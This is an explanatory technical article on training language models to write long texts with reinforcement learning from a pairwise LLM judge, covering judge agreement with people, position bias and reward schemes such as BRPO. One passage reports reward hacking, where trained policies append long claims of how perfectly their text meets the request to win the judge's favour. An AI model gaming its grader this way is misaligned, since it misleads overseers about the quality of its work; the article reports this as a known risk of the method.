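# Training language models to write long texts with a pairwise LLM judge as the reward

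## Why long-form writing is trained with a judge

Researchers can train a small language model to write better long texts by using a stronger model as a judge. The small model writes a story, report or essay, and the judge compares it with another text for the same instruction. The outcome becomes the reward for reinforcement learning, a family of techniques in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Several groups applied this method to long-form writing in 2025, when imitating example texts seemed to have reached its limit and the automatic checks that worked for mathematics could not be used for writing.

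### Imitation and reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. After a first phase of training on enormous amounts of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect instructions with good answers and adjust the model's parameters so that those answers become more probable. For an instruction $x$ and an example answer with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT maximises

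$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the example's next token, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The sum runs over single tokens and has no term for the text as a whole.

Reinforcement learning does not use an example answer. Instead, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own text, called a draft. A person, a program or another model then gives the draft a numerical reward, $r(x, y)$, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded drafts more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward over the policy's own drafts, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)]$. In practice, the algorithm uses the advantage, which is how much better a draft did than expected, so a win changes the policy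 little if it was already winning every time. Most set-ups also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the model that training started from.

Reinforcement learning can optimise goals that concern a whole sequence and are not easily differentiable, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe as a key advantage in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. No formula gives the effect of a small parameter change on a reader's opinion of an essay, so developers cannot optimise that opinion directly. They can use reinforcement learning because it needs only the opinion, not the formula.

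### Why imitation seemed to stall

SFT first helped models write longer texts. *LongWriter* (2024), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, found that models able to read 100,000 tokens struggled to write more than 2,000 words, and traced the limit to fine-tuning data with too few long answers. Including 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words in training enabled existing models to write more than 10,000 words.

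It was harder to raise quality the same way. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Existing language models write most of the long examples, which caps the new model's quality at the level of the old ones. The SFT objective also gives no explicit signal for properties of the whole text, such as coherence. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that collecting examples for every kind of writing task is a burden, and that human-written texts bring copyright problems. It is the fullest published account of judge-based writing training with the PPO algorithm.

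Lei and colleagues also found that doubling the number of SFT examples from 12,000 to 24,000 left the average writing score of a 7-billion-parameter model practically unchanged, as did further SFT on the best answers in their reinforcement learning data. The training data come from *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), where the 12,000 examples were the better-scoring half of a pool of 24,000. If Lei and colleagues used the same two sets, the added examples were the lower-scoring half, which weakens the first comparison. The second comparison does not have this problem, but it covers only models that had already been through SFT on writing.

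Training with a judge changes what limits the policy, which can keep improving as long as the judge can distinguish its better drafts from its worse ones. Recognising the better of two essays may be easier than writing it.

### Why a story has no answer key

Rewards are easiest to compute in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the model's final number with the known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines such a reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. If the question is 17 times 23, a final answer of 391 earns a reward of 1 regardless of the words around it. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper describes a spectrum of tasks, with mathematics and code at one end, questions with loosely structured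 answers in the middle, and creative writing and open conversation at the other end.

An instruction to write a story about a lighthouse keeper has too many good answers to list. A rule that scored stories by their similarity to one reference story would penalize the policy for choosing a different plot.

Rules can still score some qualities of a long text, such as its length. In LongWriter-Zero, an essay requested at 3,000 words earns the full length reward if it has between 2,700 and 3,300 words, and less if it is shorter or longer. But a policy can easily satisfy this rule with nearly identical paragraphs, so Wu, Bai and colleagues had to penalise repetition separately. Judging whether an argument holds together, or whether an ending follows from what came before, requires reading the text.

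### From human readers to a model in the loop

The first readers were people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes it, annotators rank several answers to the same instruction, developers train a reward model to predict the rankings, and PPO then trains the policy to score well with the reward model. The reward model is itself a neural network that gives any text a single number. Its usual training objective, which LongWriter-Zero also uses, is to minimise

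$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the text that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred text's score rises above the other's. Human comparisons go in, and grades for single texts come out.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that even in RLHF, a model supplies the reward during training. That model is trained on human labels, typically tens of thousands of them. The Anthropic team replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. They had a model write two responses to each of many provocative prompts, then asked a model in multiple-choice form which response was better according to one of about ten written principles. They mixed these choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference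 model on the mixture, and used that model's scores as the reward. This was the start of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Lee and colleagues at Google tested directly whether the source of the labels mattered, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from a large language model, then asked people to compare the results. On summaries, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy over the SFT baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy over the baseline 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

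Direct-RLAIF removes the reward model, which learns from texts the policy wrote before training and becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes. Instead, an off-the-shelf model grades each new text from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT baseline 74% of the time. However, these were short summaries of Reddit posts, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for a ten-page report.

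The writing studies of 2025 varied this design. Lei and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model during training to compare texts instead of grading them. Jia and colleagues first trained their own judge, a generative reward model that writes a critique and then scores two texts side by side. Wu, Bai and colleagues kept the older design, with a reward model trained on human preferences.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the step from human to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers text $y_1$ to text $y_2$ with the probability that a model does. The outcome of training then depends on how closely the model's probabilities match people's, and on how the model's biases affect the policy trained on its preferences.

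### Grading one text or comparing two

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives a single text a number, from pairwise comparison, in which it chooses between two texts.

For the lighthouse story, a pointwise judge receives the instruction and one draft, and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, with a reason. A pairwise judge also receives a second story about a lighthouse keeper, called the reference text, and returns a verdict that one of the two is better or that they tie.

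To prepare their training data, Lei and colleagues have a judge grade texts from 1 to 10 on several criteria and average the results. During training they have a judge compare two texts instead, because they consider pointwise grades too coarse and too variable. If two drafts of different quality both get an 8, the policy learns nothing from the difference. They prompt the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and to rule against a text with severe repetition.

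Liu and colleagues worked mainly with pointwise scores because pairwise judging greatly increases the computation in GRPO, an algorithm that samples several drafts for each instruction. Grading eight drafts individually takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28. Comparing each draft with a single reference text instead reduces the number to eight.

### The loop in five steps

In Writing-RL the policy is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that has already gone through SFT on writing tasks (Lei and colleagues also trained models of 8 and 14 billion). The reward judge, meaning the model whose verdicts supply the reward, is Qwen-Plus, a larger commercial model from Alibaba. One round of training runs like this:

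1. **Instruction.** The program draws a batch of 32 writing instructions from a pool of about 3,000.
2. **Draft.** The policy writes a text for each instruction, up to 10,000 tokens long. That is very roughly 7,500 English words.
3. **Comparison.** Qwen-Plus reads the instruction, a reference text and the draft, and decides which text is better. The reference texts come from stronger models and from the policy as it was before training.
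4. **Reward.** A win earns the draft 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
5. **Update.** PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, adjusts the parameters so that winning drafts become more likely. Then the next batch begins.

Lei and colleagues repeat this about 400 times, producing about 12,800 drafts and as many verdicts. They report that a run takes 24 hours on eight GPUs and that the judge costs about $54, which is less than half a cent per verdict. Preparing the reference texts was a one-time cost of about $609.

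The method has two main risks. The first is preference leakage, in which a trained model's scores rise because the models that write, judge and evaluate are related, for instance because they belong to one family or learned from one another's texts. The second is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get higher rewards from the judge without writing better. For example, Jia and colleagues report that in creative writing, models trained on human preferences append long explanations of how perfectly their text meets the request.

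### How researchers score the finished models

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, appear repeatedly in this literature. Each uses an evaluation judge, a language model that scores the trained policy, so the results depend on a model's judgments in both training and evaluation.

- **WritingBench** has 1,239 tasks in its first version and 1,000 in the final version by Wu, Mei and colleagues, spread over six domains from law to literature. For each task a language model generates five criteria, and a specially trained critic model grades the text from 1 to 10 on each.
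- **LongBench-Write**, which came out of the LongWriter project, has 120 tasks that test long output. In the version that Lei and colleagues use, the judge grades six qualities, among them accuracy, coherence and reading experience, from 1 to 5, and need not consider whether the text has the requested length.
- **Creative-Writing-Bench** is the creative-writing part of EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence in language models. The judge writes a critical analysis of a story and then scores it from 0 to 20 on a list of criteria.
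- **Arena-Hard-V2** has 500 difficult general prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default judge, according to Liu and colleagues. It works by pairwise comparison with a baseline model's answers. Its predecessor, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced, drew its prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots. The default instructions, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces, tell the judge to write its own answer first and then to compare both texts with it.

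## How a judge model compares two texts

In Writing-RL, the reward for each draft depends on one reply from the judge model, Qwen-Plus. The training program fills a template with the writing instruction and two texts, sends it to the judge, and reads a single letter from the end of the reply. If that letter is often wrong, the policy is trained on wrong rewards, so it matters how often a judge agrees with human readers. In published tests, agreement ranged from barely better than chance to about 80%, depending largely on how the two texts differed.

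### From instruction to verdict

Lei and colleagues adapted their template from WritingBench and from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), an early study of language models as judges of chatbots. The template opens with a request for the model to act as an impartial judge of answers from two assistants, A and B, and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better.

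For the half of the roughly 3,000 training instructions that come from LongWriter's data, the judge gets a fixed list of criteria, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The other half come from WritingBench's data, where a language model has written separate criteria for each instruction. Some of the fixed criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, suit a report better than a story like the lighthouse one. Criteria written for that story might instead include whether the keeper's isolation shows in what he does, or whether the storm at the end follows from the earlier scenes.

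After the criteria, Lei and colleagues instruct the judge to compare the two texts, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. The verdict has a fixed format, which lets a program find it in the reply. Because the explanation comes first, the judge can draw on it when giving the verdict. The draft is always text B, so a verdict of B means the draft wins. Since the verdict omits the margin, a draft that barely beats its reference text earns the same reward as one that is far better.

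Besides the rule against severe repetition, the template includes warnings not to let the order of the texts, their length or the names of the assistants influence the verdict. The length warning and the repetition rule both guard against padding, which is an easy way to make a text look more substantial. But a judge can fail to follow these instructions. Lei and colleagues also choose the order of the texts deliberately rather than relying on the warning alone.

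Adding criteria to a judge's prompt helps more with some kinds of writing than others. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared the judgments of seven language models with those of human experts, measuring accuracy as the share of pairs where the model preferred the same text as the experts. On one set of research reports, adding criteria raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On pairs of creative texts, it barely changed the average, from 57.7% to 57.8%. Perhaps experts can list in advance what a good research report must contain, but not what will make a story good.

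### How Lei and colleagues chose Qwen-Plus

To choose a reward judge, Lei and colleagues tested four models on 300 pairs of texts. Five paid annotators also read each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict.

| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.82 | $3.00 / $15.00 | 5.35 s |
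| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | $0.57 / $2.29 | not reported |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.75 | $0.40 / $1.20 | 1.16 s |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.70 | $2.50 / $10.00 | 2.19 s |

Qwen-Plus gave the same verdict as the majority on three-quarters of the pairs. With only 300 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish Qwen-Plus from DeepSeek-R1 and gives only weak evidence of a difference between Qwen-Plus and GPT-4o. Claude agreed with people more often, but it costs 7.5 times as much per input token and 12.5 times as much per output token. If it used the same number of tokens, the judge's cost for one training run would rise from $54 to between $400 and $670.

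Lei and colleagues chose the judge for the reward partly on price. They also wanted a different model from GPT-4o and Claude, which often serve as evaluation judges, so that they would not be training the policy on the preferences of the same model that evaluates it.

The meaning of the 0.75 agreement depends on what the annotators were looking for. Lei and colleagues told them to imagine themselves as the user and to focus on whether the content was correct and made proper use of any source material. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test is therefore good evidence that Qwen-Plus can detect errors and failures to use source material properly, but weaker evidence that it can tell a good story from a dull one.

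### Harder comparisons

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests judges only on stories. Its 2,480 test pairs come from a Reddit forum where people post stories answering prompts and readers vote on them. Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality, because older stories have had more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to win. The Stanford team therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later and led by at least 25%. They then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

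Among judges with no special training for this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the readers on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% and GPT-4.1 reached 70%. Qwen2.5-7B, the base of Writing-RL's policy, reached 60%, so it would make a much weaker judge of stories than the large models. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The best of these reached 78% with only 8 billion parameters.

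All of these stories were by people, whereas a reward judge reads text from a model. To check whether the result carried over, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 of the prompts. Their best reward model ranked the stories, and crowd-workers preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. This test was much smaller, but even the best and worst of 64 stories were hard to rank in a way that matched people's preferences. Drafts from a single policy may be just as hard to rank.

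In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) removed easy clues to which text was better. They had 20 language models write texts in eight genres, from poetry to advertising, and discarded those with serious errors. Trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

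On these pairs, 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The best in English was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7%, then Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. Reward models that output a single number averaged 52.7%. Such models reach about 95% on RewardBench, a general test where the worse answer often contains an error or something unsafe. Judges seem to be much better at finding mistakes than at recognising good style.

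Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Chen and colleagues tested their judges on a sample of 526 texts from the same benchmark. Without criteria in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, Kimi-K2.6 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and GLM-5.1 59%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, scored highest, at 64%. Differences of a few points mean little in a sample this small, but none of the judges came close to the agreement that Lei and colleagues measured.

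Length alone does not explain the low scores. The creative texts in this sample average about 3,500 tokens, and the judges were no less accurate on the longer ones. On research reports and scientific surveys, however, accuracy tended to fall with length. Chen and colleagues describe one failure that is relevant to any judge of long reports. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered a lot of background, but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

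A judge does not have to be right every time to be useful for training. Suppose that one draft is better than its reference text, another is worse, and the judge is right with probability $a$. Ignoring ties, the better draft earns $a$ on average and the worse one earns $1-a$, so the average difference in reward is

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1.$$

If the judge is 75% accurate, the difference is 0.5, and if it is 55% accurate, the difference is 0.1. The policy can still learn from the smaller difference if the judge's mistakes are random and there are enough verdicts for them to cancel out over many drafts.

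Mistakes that always go in the same direction do not cancel out. In the test by Ying and colleagues, 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on English scripts, meaning they mostly preferred the script that the annotators liked less. Three scored only 17%. The percentages imply only about 23 script pairs, too few to draw a general conclusion. But if the pattern held, a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write scripts that the annotators consider worse.

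### Does it help to write out the reasons?

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style requires explicit reasoning. The three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, averaged about 65% across English and Chinese, compared with 52.7% for models that output only a number. The 81.8% they report for generative models is the English score of only one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Two different number-only models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error and also weakens the comparison.

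By contrast, Fein and colleagues found that generative reward models did better without writing their reasons first. The version trained to output only the letter of the better story reached 78%, and the version trained to give reasons before choosing reached 72%.

The two studies differ in several ways:

- **What they compared.** Fein and colleagues trained both versions on the same preferences, so the reasoning was the main difference. Ying and colleagues compared finished models that also differ in their base model, their training data and their training method. Two of their three reasoning models did not do especially well, so reasoning alone cannot explain the success of the third.
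- **Where the reasoning came from.** Fein and colleagues taught their judges to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which was itself right on only 70% of the pairs. The developers of RM-R1 used reinforcement learning, which rewards a chain of reasoning when it ends in the right verdict.
- **What counted as the right answer.** In LitBench it was the more popular of two stories by people. In WritingPreferenceBench it was the text that trained annotators graded higher, using a written scale. Reasoning step by step may suit a written scale better than it suits a popularity contest.

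Results for untrained judges are also inconclusive about whether reasoning improves accuracy. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1). Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. On creative texts without criteria, reasoning raised its accuracy from 62% to 64%, but across all their tasks and settings it lowered the average from 58% to 53%. The benefit of training on relevant human preferences is better established than the benefit of reasoning. The short explanation in Writing-RL's template may still help a researcher inspect the verdicts, but there is little reason to assume it makes them more accurate.

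### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which text comes first. Lei and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, say that language models tend to favour the first text. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. The judge they trained on a selection of Claude's answers initially favoured the second text.

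Newer models still have this problem, but to very different degrees. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same position in both orders, which means it picked a different text each time. On the creative pairs, this happened 10.6% of the time with Kimi-K2.6, 46.0% with GPT-5.2, 62.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

The most direct remedy is to ask twice, with the texts in both orders, and to treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows how much this can help. Its accuracy over both orders was 58.4%. Whenever it contradicted itself, one of its two verdicts was right and the other wrong, so its accuracy on those pairs was exactly 50%. If it rarely declared a tie, its accuracy $a$ on the remaining 38% of pairs follows from

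$$0.62 \times 0.5 + 0.38 \times a = 0.584,$$

which gives about 72%. Asking twice would therefore identify a smaller set of much more reliable verdicts. But a consistent judge is not necessarily an accurate one. The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6, which rarely contradicted itself, gives only 57%.

Lei and colleagues instead ask the judge once per comparison and always show the draft second. They expect this order to put the draft at a disadvantage, which they see as useful pressure on the policy to write something clearly better. Asking once also halves the number of verdicts, but the judge is so cheap that this saves only about $54 per run.

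Always placing the draft second leaves the judge's bias toward the first text in every verdict. If a draft and its reference text are so close in quality that the judge chooses whichever comes first, asking in both orders produces a tie, which scores 0.5. With the draft always second, the draft loses and the policy gets a reward of 0, the same as for a terrible draft. A draft that is slightly better than its reference text can lose in the same way.

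The bias mostly affects close comparisons, and it may matter more for some kinds of writing than for others, so it does not lower every draft's reward by the same amount. If it did, it would do little harm, because the expected reward would fall equally and the advantage would stay the same. The method also assumes that Qwen-Plus favours the first text, which Lei and colleagues do not report testing. If Qwen-Plus favours the second text instead, the draft will win close comparisons that it does not deserve to win.

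Another option is to choose the order at random for each comparison, as Fein and colleagues did when they tested their trained generative judges. This takes no more computation than a fixed order and favours neither text on average, but it makes individual rewards noisier. None of these remedies affects other faults, such as a judge's tendency to favour texts it wrote itself (self-preference) or contradictory rankings, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

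### Training a judge for writing

Jia and colleagues tried to reduce errors and position bias by training their own judge. They started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with 32 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, and trained it to compare exactly two texts. They found this judge simpler and more accurate than one that could compare any number of texts.

The team at Alibaba had about 200,000 human preferences between pairs of texts, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They first trained an ordinary reward model on the whole set, then used it to score the writing pairs. They kept about 10,000 pairs in which the preferred text scored high and clearly above the other. This filter removes many mislabelled pairs, but probably also many of the close comparisons that are hardest for a writing judge.

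The judge writes some of its own criteria, following a longer template than the one in Writing-RL. It first identifies the type of request, such as creative writing or a factual question. It has four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness) and adds others specific to the request and the two texts. It then compares the texts on each criterion, assigns weights that add up to 100%, and calculates a weighted average. It ends by giving each text a score from 0 to 10, and the higher score wins. For a farewell card to a pet, the judge could add a criterion for warmth and give it more weight than usefulness.

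**Learning from consistent examples.** To teach the format, Jia and colleagues took 1,000 pairs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each in both orders. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the human preference both times. This filter removes verdicts that depend on position, because if Claude had favoured whichever text came first, it would have been wrong in one of the two orders. The 500 remaining pairs, each used in both orders, gave 1,000 examples, and the team fine-tuned the model on these once.

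**Reinforcement learning.** The judge was then trained with GRPO on pairs with known human preferences. It wrote several critiques of each pair, and each critique received a reward of 1 if it scored the preferred text higher, −1 if it scored the other text higher, and 0 if the scores were equal. A separate reward encouraged the judge to keep its scores between 0 and 10.

Jia and colleagues made two changes to this basic scheme. The first concerns the margin. If the preferred text has the score $S_c$ and the rejected text the score $S_r$, and the preferred text leads by less than two points, the reward for a correct verdict shrinks to

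$$\frac{S_c - S_r}{2}.$$

The judge receives a reward of only 0.25 for scores of 7.5 and 7.0, but the full reward for scores of 8 and 6. This encourages it to give the two texts clearly different scores.

The other change is a weight against position bias. The training data contain each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should choose the first text half the time. In each batch, the program counts how often the judge chose each position. It multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict for the first text by

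$$\frac{\text{number of verdicts for the second text}}{\text{half the batch size}},$$

and does the reverse for a correct verdict for the second text. If a batch of 64 verdicts contains 40 for the first text and 24 for the second, a correct verdict for the first text counts 24/32, or 0.75, and one for the second counts 40/32, or 1.25. The judge thus learns more from being right about the position that it has been neglecting. Even without this weight, the share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50% during training. The weight made it vary less from batch to batch. Neither result proves that the judge gives the same verdict when the order of a particular pair changes, since a judge can choose each position half the time overall and still contradict itself.

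Jia and colleagues ended training earlier than planned because finding enough useful pairs took too long. GRPO learns from differences between critiques for the same pair, so the program skipped pairs on which the critiques were all right or all wrong. Eventually it was skipping more than 95% of all pairs. Accuracy on the test set still showed no clear sign of levelling off when training stopped, and they think the judge they went on to use was probably suboptimal.

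The finished judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of pairs in a test of cultural and creative writing, compared with 53.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On everyday texts such as messages to friends, it agreed on 54.8% and Claude on 46.8%. It scored 87.4% on RewardBench, although it had trained only on Chinese writing. This higher score is further evidence that judging style is harder than catching mistakes. The ordinary reward model, which had learned from all 200,000 preferences, scored higher than the judge on both writing tests, with 64.7% on the first and 62.8% on the second.

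A generative judge writes a somewhat different critique each time, so taking a majority vote over several verdicts can improve its accuracy. When Jia and colleagues used eight verdicts, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday texts. Voting reduces random errors, but it takes eight times as much compute and cannot correct a preference that appears in all eight critiques.

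## What a draft is compared with, and the reward it earns

A pairwise judge compares each draft with a second text, which can be one that another model wrote before training or another draft that the policy has just written for the same instruction. The choice affects how many verdicts the training needs, how hard it is for a draft to win, and what a win means. A draft that beats the policy's other drafts may still be bad, whereas beating a prepared text means meeting a standard that the policy didn't set.

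### A reference text prepared in advance

In Writing-RL, each instruction comes with reference texts from before training. If $y$ is the draft and $y_{\text{ref}}$ the current reference text, the reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge prefers } y, \\ 0.5 & \text{if it declares a tie,} \\ 0 & \text{if it prefers } y_{\text{ref}}. \end{cases}$$

Each draft takes one judge call, so $N$ drafts take $N$ calls. The policy is not shown the reference text, and its reward depends only on whether its draft beat that text. A better reference text therefore makes winning harder but doesn't give the policy an example to imitate.

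*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main weakness of comparing every draft with the same text as a loss of resolution. Such comparisons show which drafts beat that text, but give little information about which of two winning drafts is better. With only three possible rewards, as in Writing-RL, two winning drafts always earn the same reward.

### Comparing drafts with one another

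The most thorough alternative is to have the policy write a group of $N$ drafts for one instruction and to compare every pair. The reward of draft $i$ is its win rate,

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other drafts that } i \text{ beats}}{N-1}.$$

Comparing every pair of $N$ drafts takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for eight drafts. Zhang and colleagues, who train models for tasks such as travel planning, judge each pair in both orders to counter position bias, which doubles the number of calls to 56. They also replace the win rates with ranks, so the best draft earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the others are evenly spaced in between, however much or little the drafts differ.

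Jia and colleagues need far fewer calls. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), picks one draft from the group at random and uses it as a temporary reference text for the others. A draft's reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if draft } i \text{ scores higher than the reference in every vote,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The judge can vote once or several times on each pair. With one vote per pair, a group of 16 drafts takes 15 calls, whereas comparing every draft with every other would take 120.

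Jia and colleagues first considered using the best draft from an earlier round as the reference, but found that it soon became too weak as the policy improved. Their judge also compares only two texts at a time, so finding the best of 16 drafts would have required a separate model to grade them. A random draft from the current group is always up to date and can be picked without grading.

### Four drafts under three designs

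Suppose the policy writes four stories about the lighthouse keeper. Story A is the best, followed by B, C and D. There is also a prepared reference text, which is better than C but worse than B. If the judge makes no mistakes and votes once, the stories earn these rewards:

| Story | Prepared reference | Win rate against all others | BRPO, if B is the reference | BRPO, average over all four possible references |
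|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Judge calls | 4 | 6 | 3 | |

The prepared reference separates the better two stories from the worse two, and the win rate distinguishes all four. BRPO divides the group at a random point. Zhang and colleagues object that the rewards from any one group are coarse, but averaged over many groups, they put the stories in the right order.

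If all four stories are worse than the prepared reference, each earns 0. GRPO compares each draft's reward with the group average, so these verdicts give it no training signal. PPO discourages all four stories if its value model predicted that some would win, but the rewards don't distinguish A, the least bad, from the others. The other two designs give the same rewards as before, so A still earns the maximum.

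Comparing drafts with each other keeps the training going when the policy is weak, but a fault that all the drafts share doesn't lower any draft's reward. If all four stories end with the keeper waking from a dream, comparing them with each other can't penalise that ending, but comparing them with a prepared reference that has a better ending can.

Comparing drafts with one another also makes progress harder to see. Without ties, a group's average win rate is always 0.5, however good the drafts become. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such relative rewards cannot show whether training has converged, so it relies on a separate benchmark. A rising win rate against fixed reference texts does show improvement, at least by the judge's standard.

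### Do BRPO's advantages average zero?

Most algorithms subtract an expected or average reward from the reward to get the advantage. Jia and colleagues use the +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, arguing that these values already average zero. But in the example, the average over all four stories is −0.25.

The shortfall arises because the reference draft is part of the group. It cannot score higher than itself, so the formula gives it −1. In a group of $N$ drafts, this lowers the average by $1/N$.

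Ties and split votes lower it further, since they also count as −1. Let $t$ be the share of comparisons with another draft that end in a tie or a split vote. The reference is random, so each of the two drafts is equally likely to be the better one, and a draft wins outright with probability $(1-t)/2$. Its expected reward is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t.$$

Including the reference draft, the average over the group is

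$$-\frac{1}{N} - \frac{N-1}{N}\,t.$$

With 16 drafts and 20% ties or split votes, this comes to −0.25.

BRPO has a filter that corrects much of this. If the chosen reference is unusually strong or weak, nearly all drafts get the same reward, so the program discards any group in which

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i R_i\right|}{N} > 0.6.$$

In the lighthouse example, the filter removes the case where A is the reference and every story gets −1. The stories' average rewards over the other three cases are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. These have a mean of zero and equal the win rates rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The mean is also zero in a group of 16, where only references ranked 5th to 13th pass the filter. So the claim is right with a consistent judge, but only because of the filter.

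The method fails when many votes are split. Suppose the drafts are so similar that each of the two votes on a draft is a coin toss. A draft then wins both votes a quarter of the time. Slightly more than half of 16-draft groups pass the filter, and their average advantage is about −0.4. Training therefore pushes the policy away from most of its drafts, although none is worse than the others. Giving a split vote a reward of 0 instead would remove this problem, but Jia and colleagues leave open whether to do so.

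Moving from one vote to two raised the trained model's WritingBench score from 8.29 to 8.35 out of 10, and its score on the paper's own test set from 3.84 to 3.86. These differences are too small to show a benefit, but there was no obvious harm.

A later variant, *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem altogether by comparing each draft with another draft chosen at random from the group. The comparisons take $N$ calls. A win earns 2 and a loss −2. The method adds penalties for unsuitable length and structure, then subtracts the group's average, so the advantages always average zero. The drawback is that rewards within a group depend more on luck. If story B draws A and story C draws D, B loses and C wins, so C can get the higher reward even though it is the worse story.

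### Tournaments and counts of wins

Yang and colleagues rank the drafts in a group by knockout tournament, which avoids comparing every pair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the web and write research reports, with eight drafts for each instruction. In the simplest version of their method, the program pairs the drafts at random and the judge picks a winner from each pair. The winners advance until one is left, and each win earns a point. The overall winner therefore gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four drafts none.

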